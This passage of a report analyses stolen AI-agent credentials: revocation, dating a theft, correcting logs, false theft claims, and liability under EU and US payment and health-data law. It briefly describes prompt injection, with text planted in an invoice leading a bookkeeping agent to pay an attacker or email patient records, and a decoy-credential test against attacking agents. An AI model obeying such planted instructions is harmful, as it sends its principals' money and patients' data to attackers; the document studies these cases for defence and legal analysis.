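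*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes software that holds an agent's keys in secure hardware and listens for these messages. When the organisation that manages the agent's identity revokes its access, the software destroys the keys. The agent's access tokens work only with those keys, so they stop working even at a service that has not received the message.

Within a single system, automatic revocation can work quickly. *Optional Traps* (2026) reports a test in which a gateway cut off agents that used a decoy credential. Three attacking agents lost access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the gateway offered them the decoy. Revocation was immediate, so those times mostly reflect how long the agents took to try it. The gateway then refused their 58 later requests while other agents continued working. In another run, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key tried the decoy anyway and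 lost its access.

Communication between organisations has been much slower in practice. In the Drift theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens three days before Cloudflare learned that its data had been taken.

### When did the theft begin?

After the credential is revoked, the firm and the bank have to correct a record that attributes 9,030 reads to the bookkeeping agent from day 12 to day 32. They need the dates of both the theft and the revocation.

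The older standards for digital certificates provide for both. A certificate issuer publishes a list of the certificates it has revoked. Under RFC 5280, the IETF standard for these lists, each entry has a revocation date. An entry can also have an "invalidity date", the date on which the issuer knows or suspects the private key was compromised, which can be earlier than the revocation date. For the bookkeeping agent, the revocation date would be day 33 and the invalidity date day 12, or earlier if the firm were unsure.

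The proposals for agents have no direct equivalent. Sweeney's draft records the time of revocation, and King and colleagues require the time and the reason, but neither has a separate field for when the compromise began. The Shared Signals message format has an optional field for the time of an event. A sender could use it for this purpose, but it is not reserved for the estimated time of a theft. Without an agreed field, an auditor's software would keep attributing all 9,030 reads to the agent.

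The date of a theft is often uncertain because copying a credential leaves little evidence. Suppose a firm's backup server logs unfamiliar logins on days 8 and 12, and the first read that the agent didn't request is also on day 12. The thief may have copied the credential on day 8 and waited. The firm can record day 8 as the earliest plausible date of the theft and day 12 as the first known misuse. Recording only day 8 would cast doubt on four days of normal work, while recording only day 12 would hide the possibility that the thief already had the credential.

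A thief with the agent's private key can sign a document today and date it day 5, so that the signature appears to predate the theft. Someone other than the agent therefore has to confirm when the document existed, for example through receipts from a transparency service. For ordinary requests, the bank's log provides this confirmation, since the bank records when each one arrives.

### Reclassifying the entries

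The bank should correct the record by adding entries that refer to the old ones, as Section 5 suggested. The firm also needs to ask the bank early to preserve its logs, because the bank might otherwise delete them after a few weeks.

If the agent attached its own identifier to each request and kept a reliable log, the two sets of records divide the reads like this:

| Days | Reads in the bank's log | In the agent's log? | Corrected entry |
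|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 7 | 180 | yes | read by the agent |
| 8 to 11 | 120 | yes | read by the agent, credential possibly compromised |
| 12 to 32 | 630 | yes | read by the agent, credential compromised |
| 12 to 32 | 8,400 | no | read by someone else, identity unknown |

The 630 reads in the third row were within the grant, so a rule that cancelled everything after day 12 would wrongly treat them as unauthorised. Readers can still see from the label that the credential alone does not prove who made those requests.

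With poorer logs, the firm may know how many of the reads were the thief's but not which ones. The accurate label for each read is then "undetermined". This fits Zhu and Wang's rule for incomplete evidence, which is that missing information should not turn into a finding for either side.

Suppose the thief paid the paper merchant's genuine bill on day 20, and the firm decides to let the payment stand, as in Section 2. The corrected entry should attribute the payment to the thief and record separately that the firm accepted it on day 34.

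The firm then has to look for later decisions that relied on the wrong entries. The bookkeeping agent may have left a bill unpaid because the thief had already paid it. The bank's detection system may now treat 430 reads a day as normal for this agent, because its baseline includes days 12 to 32. Unless the bank removes the thief's reads from that baseline, the system will take longer to detect the next theft.

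Grants to other agents are a more urgent problem. Suppose the bookkeeping agent delegated a payment run on day 15, and the thief used its credential on day 20 to delegate access to an agent of their own. Both grants carry the bookkeeping agent's name, and the bank may be unable to tell that only the first was authorised until it sees the agent's log. It is safer to revoke every grant made in the agent's name since day 8 and reissue the genuine ones. This interrupts the payment agent's work, but it cuts off the thief's agent while the firm investigates.

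### False claims of theft

If a firm can disown actions taken with a stolen credential, it could also try to disown its own actions by falsely claiming theft. Suppose the bookkeeping agent pays 4,800 euros for an order on day 25 and the firm later regrets it. The firm could revoke the credential, claim that somebody stole it on day 20 and ask for the money back.

The false claim is easier to prevent when an outsider makes it. In Liu and colleagues' system, only the organisation that made a grant can revoke it, and the software rejected all 500 test revocations signed by anyone else. However, a signature check cannot detect a false claim by the firm, because the firm is entitled to revoke its own grant.

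Comparing the two logs also works less well here, although it gives good evidence to a firm looking for a real thief. The firm controls the agent's log and could delete the entry for the payment. The bank's log would then show a payment missing from the agent's log, as it would after a theft. To prevent this, the agent's software could register a hash of its log with an outside service every hour. The firm could then no longer delete the entry unnoticed, and it could have left the payment out from the start only if it had planned the fraud before the agent paid.

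If the credential were bound to a key in secure hardware and nobody could copy that key, the firm could not plausibly claim that someone used a copy on another computer. It would have to claim that someone controlled the agent's own machine or manipulated the agent, and either might leave evidence on that machine. The bank would need a signature that covers the payee and the amount, because a standard DPoP proof covers neither.

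The estimated date of the theft warrants particular suspicion, because the firm supplies it and an earlier date lets the firm disown more actions. The firm cannot backdate the revocation, because the authorisation server sets that date. The record should include who proposed the estimated date, when, and on what evidence, and any revision should be a new entry. If the firm first says day 20 and changes it to day 12 after finding another payment it wants to disown, the bank can see the change and ask for the reason.

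If a firm disputes one payment it regrets among hundreds it accepts, its claim is open to doubt, but a careful thief might also make only one payment. The bank has a reason to insist that the agent made the payment, because it may otherwise have to refund the money, and it controls the log that the firm relies on. If neither side's records settle the matter, the result depends on which side the law requires to prove its case.

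## Who answers for the actions in payments and in health care?

Suppose that on day 20 the thief uses the bookkeeping agent's credential to send 4,800 euros from the firm's account to their own. The firm did not authorise the payment, and the bank's log attributes it to the firm's agent. Payment law treats as separate questions whether the payer authorised the payment, what the bank's record proves, and who bears the loss, so neither fact settles the last question.

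### A stolen token in the EU

Under Article 64 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive (EUR-Lex, 2025), a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The firm never consented to the thief's payment, even though the order came with the token the firm had agreed to use to express its consent. That agreement only settles how the firm gives consent, so a thief who uses the token does not consent on the firm's behalf.

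If the firm denies authorising the payment, Article 72 requires the bank to prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly and that no technical fault affected it. The bank could probably prove this from its log, because the token was genuine. But under the same article, the recorded use of a payment instrument does not necessarily prove by itself that the payer authorised the payment. The words "not necessarily" allow a court to rely on the log if the firm offers no evidence to the contrary.

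Under Article 73, the bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it, unless it reasonably suspects fraud and reports its grounds to the authorities. Article 74 determines how much of the loss the bank can pass back to the payer:

| Circumstances | The payer's largest share of the 4,800 euros |
|---|---|
| someone used a stolen or misappropriated payment instrument | 50 euros |
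| the payer could not have detected the theft before the payment | nothing |
| the thief used the instrument after the payer had reported the theft | nothing |
| the bank did not require strong customer authentication | nothing, unless the payer committed fraud |
| the payer was grossly negligent with its credentials | all of it |

Several of these could apply to the firm. It first heard of the theft on day 33, but the bank might argue that comparing the two logs would have revealed it on day 12. The bank might also allege gross negligence. The directive's preamble gives the example of keeping credentials beside the payment instrument in a form that others can easily read, and the thief found the refresh token and the login secret together in a backup.

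Strong customer authentication requires at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. The manager may have provided both on day 1, but nobody at the firm took part in the payment on day 20. If the bank should have required both proofs again and did not, it bears the loss even if the firm was grossly negligent.

Businesses can agree to give up much of this protection. Article 61 allows a bank and a business customer to agree that Articles 72 and 74 do not apply. It does not let them exclude the basic rule on consent or the duty to refund, so the business could still claim that the payment was unauthorised. But its contract may require it to prove that or to bear more of the loss. Member states may give very small firms the same protection as consumers.

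The firm must also report an unauthorised payment without undue delay after discovering it, and within 13 months of the debit unless the contract sets another limit. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Veracash* (2025), which concerned similar rules in the previous directive, that a customer who delays can lose the refund even if they report the payment within the 13 months. If the payment instrument was stolen, however, the customer loses the refund only if the delay was deliberate or grossly negligent. The thief's scheduled payment from Section 7 is easier to deal with, because Article 80 allows a payer to cancel an order for a future date until the end of the business day before. The firm could therefore stop the day-35 payment on day 34.

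A new Payment Services Regulation will replace these rules. Under Article 49 of the agreed text, which the Council of the EU issued in April 2026, a payment is not authorised if a third party initiated or modified it without the user's consent, including by using fraudulently obtained security credentials. Article 55 requires the bank to prove that the payer authorised the payment, whereas the present directive requires proof only of authentication. Even strong customer authentication does not necessarily prove authorisation. The bank must also ask the customer what happened before it rejects a claim. The later version of the text seems to number these articles one higher.

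The regulation is not yet law. According to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December. The main rules on refunds would then start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029, so the current directive will govern most disputes over agents' payments for about two more years.

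### An American household

In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers but not businesses. Under its definition, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. Suppose a woman lets an agent pay her household bills, and a thief copies the agent's token and takes 4,800 dollars from her account. The transfer is unauthorised even if the thief appeared to have authority, because the definition mentions only actual authority.

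The definition requires that she receive no benefit. Oddly, this means it excludes a payment the thief makes on her genuine electricity bill to test the token, even though she never authorised it.

The regulation also makes an exception for transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" the access device, until she notifies the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. The definition of an access device published by the CFPB, the US agency for consumer finance, covers a card, code or other means of access that the consumer may use to make transfers. A token held by her agent plausibly qualifies. But she gave the token to the agent, not to the thief, and the regulation's official commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the access device through fraud or robbery.

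She bears at most 50 dollars of the loss if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and usually at most 500 dollars if she takes longer. She can lose more if she fails to report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. Carelessness does not increase these limits, which is more generous than the European rule on gross negligence. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the bank can charge her for any of the loss only if it gave her the required information about her rights. The bank must also prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

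### An American firm

The bookkeeping firm would be in a much weaker position in the United States. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted with some variations, governs wire transfers and similar payments by businesses. Section 4A-202 starts with whether the firm authorised the order or is bound by it under agency law. If not, the order can still count as the firm's "whether or not authorized" when all of these conditions hold:

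1. The bank and the firm agreed on a security procedure for verifying payment orders.
2. The procedure is a commercially reasonable protection against unauthorised orders.
3. The bank proves that it accepted the order in good faith and followed the procedure, as well as any written instructions from the firm that restrict which orders it may accept.

The firm then has one more defence, under section 4A-203. It can recover the money if it proves that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with its payments or security procedure, nor from someone who got into its payment systems or obtained the means of access from a source it controlled. This rule applies regardless of fault, and the thief copied the credential from the firm's own backup, so the firm could not use this defence even if its security had been excellent.

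The result can therefore depend on where the theft took place:

| Where the thief got the credential | Who probably bears the 4,800 dollars, if the procedure was reasonable |
|---|---|
| the firm's backup | the firm |
| the bank's authorisation server | the bank, if the firm can prove it |
| the servers of a company that runs the agent | uncertain, because the firm may or may not control that source |
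| nobody can establish where | the firm, because it has the burden of proof |

The last row could decide many cases, because copying a credential often leaves little evidence.

The bank must first show that its procedure was reasonable. Courts consider the customer's size and usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures that similar banks and customers use. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves used a company's login details to order transfers of about $589,000 within a week. The bank's software rated the transfers as high-risk, but the bank did not warn the company, and a federal appeals court found the procedure unreasonable. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), a company had declined to have two employees approve each transfer, and another appeals court made it bear a loss of $440,000.

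By this standard, a bank that accepts bearer tokens may be protected now but lose that protection in a few years. If sender-constrained tokens become common for agents' payments, the bank will find it harder to defend a procedure that anyone with a copied token can pass. A firm that rejects sender-constrained tokens as inconvenient would be in a position closer to Choice Escrow's.

The bookkeeping firm could also have protected itself by giving the supplier list to the bank as an agreed restriction, but it gave the list only to its agent. With that restriction in place, the bank could not have held the firm to a payment to the thief under section 4A-202, since the thief was not on the list.

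### When the agent was hijacked

Suppose instead that nobody copied the token, and text planted in an invoice led the agent itself to send the 4,800 to an attacker. The firm did not want this payment either, but the law is less likely to treat it as unauthorised:

| Rule | Copied token | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | unauthorised, because the payer did not consent | disputed, because the chosen agent gave the order in the agreed form |
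| agreed EU regulation | explicitly unauthorised | unclear whether a third party "initiated or modified" the payment |
| US Regulation E, consumers | unauthorised | probably outside the protection |
| US Article 4A, businesses | unauthorised, but often binding on the firm | possibly binding under agency law, and otherwise under the security procedure |

In the EU, the firm could argue that it consented only to payments to approved suppliers, and the bank could answer that it never saw that limit. The new regulation provides a refund to people who were tricked into making a payment themselves only if they are consumers and the fraudster impersonated their payment provider. The bookkeeping firm is not a consumer, and an invoice with hidden instructions is a different kind of deception.

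The difficulty under Regulation E is the exception for a person the consumer furnished with the access device. Under the official commentary, if a family member or co-worker, for example, exceeds the authority the consumer gave them, the consumer is fully liable until the bank is notified. The comparison is imperfect because a program is not a person. A court might regard the company running the agent as the person the consumer furnished with access, or treat the agent as her own tool and the transfer as hers. She would probably lose either way, although she could argue that the attacker initiated the transfer.

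RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary by Arzu Abbasova, argues that fraudsters now need to fool only the AI that people ask for help, and that regulation has not caught up. The wording of the payment rules supports her argument, because they distinguish a payer who acts from a stranger who acts in the payer's name, and a hijacked agent fits neither description well.

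### Does a signed mandate prove more than a token?

Payment companies are developing better records of what customers allow their agents to buy. The underlying problem is that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). In *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, the American lawyers Wagner and Mushahwar likewise expect disputes to depend on whether anyone can prove what the customer told the agent to do.

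The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations, uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed statements of what the customer allows. If the customer is present, they sign for a particular purchase at a particular price. Otherwise, they sign in advance for a type of purchase, with limits such as a maximum price, and the agent later chooses a purchase that fits.

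Applied to the bookkeeping firm, the two forms differ a great deal in what they prove:

| Evidence for the 4,800-euro payment | What it shows | How an attacker could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| a bearer token | the token permitted a payment of this size | copy the token |
| a mandate signed on day 1 with limits and the supplier list | the firm allowed payments of this kind to these suppliers | gain use of the agent and find a payment that fits |
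| a mandate signed for this payee and amount | whoever held the firm's signing key approved this payment | steal that key or deceive the manager |

A mandate for a single payment is much stronger evidence of approval than a token. A thief who copied the mandate could not change the payee, and the bank could refuse to accept it twice. But the manager has to approve each payment, which removes the main benefit of using an agent.

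The mandate signed in advance keeps that benefit but proves less. It would stop the payment to the thief if the bank checked the list. It would not show that the agent chose a payment for the firm's purposes. Nor would it show that the agent made the choice at all, unless the mandate also required a signature with the agent's own key. If the firm signed a mandate for "any payment up to 5,000 euros", the bank would have a valid signature but hardly any more information than it gets from the token.

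Swiss banks already face this problem. In *When AI Agents Pay*, the Swiss lawyer Ruggle reports that Mastercard and three card issuers completed the country's first authenticated payment by an AI agent in May 2026. Swiss law has long accepted standing orders, but these fix the payee and amount in advance. If a customer asks an agent to book a suitable hotel in Geneva for at most 700 francs, neither the hotel nor the price is known when the customer gives permission. Ruggle asks under what conditions a payment that the system chose can count as the customer's own instruction. A signature on the mandate does not answer this, because it covers only the limits the customer set, not the choice the system made within them.

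A signature also does not settle who bears the loss. In the EU, it would be evidence for the court to weigh under Article 72, and the firm could still show that someone had stolen the signing key. In the United States, a mandate could count as a written instruction restricting payments under section 4A-202, but only if the bank had received it and agreed to apply it. Lukka's *BFSI Summit* (2026), a report on a panel of payment executives in India, cites no finished standard. In it, Pramod Mulani of the payment company Juspay expected standards within 12 to 18 months and said the industry was still deciding which information should be sent with a payment.

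European law may also limit what the bank can check. Some agents may work through a payment initiation provider, a licensed company that starts payments from customers' accounts at banks. Under the agreed regulation, the bank must not verify the consent a customer gave to this company. The company would then have to enforce the limits in the customer's mandate when it starts a payment, and the mandate would serve as evidence afterwards.

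### Patient records

Health data raises the same questions about authorisation, proof and loss, but a refund cannot undo the disclosure of a medical record. Suppose a clinic's billing agent has access to patient records and a thief copies the agent's credential. The dates and numbers are the same as in Section 5, so the thief makes 8,400 of the 9,030 reads that the log attributes to the agent. On day 33, a patient complains that a stranger knows about their treatment.

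In the United States, rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) require the clinic to have audit controls that record and examine activity in systems holding electronic health information. The clinic's log recorded the reads, but the rule also requires someone to examine them. A clinic that never looked at the jump from 30 reads a day to 430 would find it hard to show that it had examined the activity. Separate provisions require the clinic to give each user a unique identifier and to verify the identity of whoever seeks access. Both requirements are hard to meet when an agent shares an API key with other programs.

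Under HIPAA, whether access is a breach depends on whether the rules permitted it, not on whose name is in the log. Each of the thief's reads can therefore be part of a breach even though the credential was valid. The law presumes that impermissible access is a breach unless the clinic shows a low probability that the information was compromised. In assessing that probability, the clinic must consider factors such as how sensitive the data is, who obtained it, and whether they actually viewed it.

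The clinic also has to prove that it sent every required notice or that no notice was due. If it can match the log with the agent's own records, it can notify only the patients whose records the thief read. Otherwise, it may have to notify everyone whose record appears among the 9,030 reads, because it cannot prove that any particular read was the agent's.

The wrong name in the log can also hide the theft from patients who ask about it. HIPAA entitles them to an accounting of disclosures, which lists who outside the clinic received their health information over the previous six years. The list leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and the clinic's normal operations. Software that compiles it from the log could classify the thief's reads as billing and omit them. Even after correcting the log, the clinic might dispute whether a theft belongs on the list. In a 2021 case about the M.D.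 Anderson cancer centre, a federal appeals court held that a "disclosure" under HIPAA requires an affirmative act, so the theft of a device did not automatically count. That ruling does not remove the duty to notify patients of a breach, because the definition of a breach also covers unauthorised access.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, unauthorised disclosure of personal data or access to it. A thief's access is unauthorised here too, even though the stolen credential is valid.

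Whether the attacker copied the token or hijacked the agent matters much less for notification than for payments. If planted text made the agent email patient records to a stranger, the stranger would still have received data the clinic was not permitted to give them. This would normally be a breach under both laws. The clinic cannot avoid its duties by pointing out that its own agent sent the message.

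### When does the clock start?

| | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| whom the clinic must tell | affected patients and the US health department | the data protection authority, and patients if the risk to them is high |
| deadline | patients without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days after discovery | the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible |
| what starts the clock | the clinic knew of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence | the clinic became aware of the breach |
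| when no notice is due | the clinic shows a low probability of compromise | the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk |

Copying the credential does not by itself start either clock. The patient's complaint on day 33 may not start the GDPR clock either. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, an organisation counts as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data, and it may carry out a short investigation first. If the clinic reaches that point at 10:00 on day 34, it has until 10:00 on day 37 to notify the authority. It can supply missing details later, so it does not have to separate the thief's reads from the agent's by then. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the period to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches.

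HIPAA gives the clinic more time but can count that time from before the clinic discovered the theft. If the clinic discovered the theft on day 33, it would have to notify patients by day 93 at the latest. But a regulator might argue that reasonable diligence would have revealed the sudden increase on day 13, which would make day 73 the latest possible date. The clinic could answer that a large billing job might have caused the increase, which would be more convincing if it had looked into the increase.

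A clinic that uses an outside company's AI agent also depends on that company to tell it about a breach. Under the GDPR, a company that processes data for the clinic must report a breach to it without undue delay, and under the board's guidelines the clinic counts as aware once it receives the report. Under HIPAA, the company has up to 60 days to tell the clinic, which then usually has up to 60 days to notify patients, so patients could wait up to 120 days. If the company is legally the clinic's agent, the clinic's 60 days start when the company discovers the breach. The AI agent is not a legal agent under HIPAA, so an alert from it counts as discovery only if someone at the clinic or the company knew of the alert or should have known.

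Patients seeking compensation cannot sue under HIPAA itself and have to rely on state law, although the health department can fine the clinic. The GDPR gives patients a right to compensation for harm caused by an infringement. In December 2023, in a case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice decided that the organisation holding the data must prove its security was appropriate. A log of valid credentials would be weak proof if a copied credential was enough to get in.

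### Who should bear the loss?

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes that US law does not allow an AI agent to be held legally responsible. Responsibility could therefore fall on the principal, the company that provides the agent, or the service that accepted the credential.

The principal chose the agent, decided how much authority to give it, and often stores the credential. If principals bore no loss, they would have little reason to set low limits or protect their backups, and more to gain from falsely claiming theft. These arguments for making principals bear losses apply well to a firm that left its credentials readable. They are weaker for a household, which cannot inspect an agent provider's servers. They also fail where the principal could not have noticed the theft because the bank held the only complete log.

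The provider writes the software, and may hold tokens for thousands of customers, as Drift and Composio did. It can protect them all by binding the tokens to keys, which no customer can do alone. Nirav Kamdar of Amazon Pay, quoted by Lukka, would hold the customer responsible for failing to set proper safeguards, but the regulated company behind the agent responsible if the agent exceeds a clear mandate. UK regulators' guidance is similar in that businesses remain responsible for their agents' actions under existing consumer law, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). However, a small provider may be unable to pay for a theft that affects all its customers at once, and its contract may exclude most of its liability. Wagner and Mushahwar advise companies to check what their contracts provide if an agent is compromised, and whether they would get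 access to its logs.

The service decides which credentials to accept. A bank can require sender-constrained tokens, hold unusual payments and limit total spending, and it can spread the remaining losses over many customers. But the bank can't see planted text in an invoice, and under the agreed EU regulation it isn't allowed to check what the customer told a payment initiation provider.

When an unauthorised payment goes through a licensed payment initiation provider, EU law already requires the bank to refund the customer first and the provider to compensate the bank if the provider is liable. The provider must also prove that the part of the transaction under its control worked properly. This suits thefts of agent credentials, because the customer does not have to find out whose server leaked before getting the money back. The bank and the provider have most of the relevant logs and can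 settle liability between themselves. But many companies that supply agents may not be licensed payment providers, and the bank could then recover money from them only under a contract or through a claim under general law.

A hijacked agent is a harder case for this approach because the bank's check worked and no provider can yet promise that its model will ignore every planted instruction. The provider is still better placed than most customers to reduce the risk, for example by blocking payments to payees that appear only in an invoice. A firm has a weaker claim to compensation from the provider if it deliberately allowed payments to anyone after the provider had offered to limit them to a supplier list.
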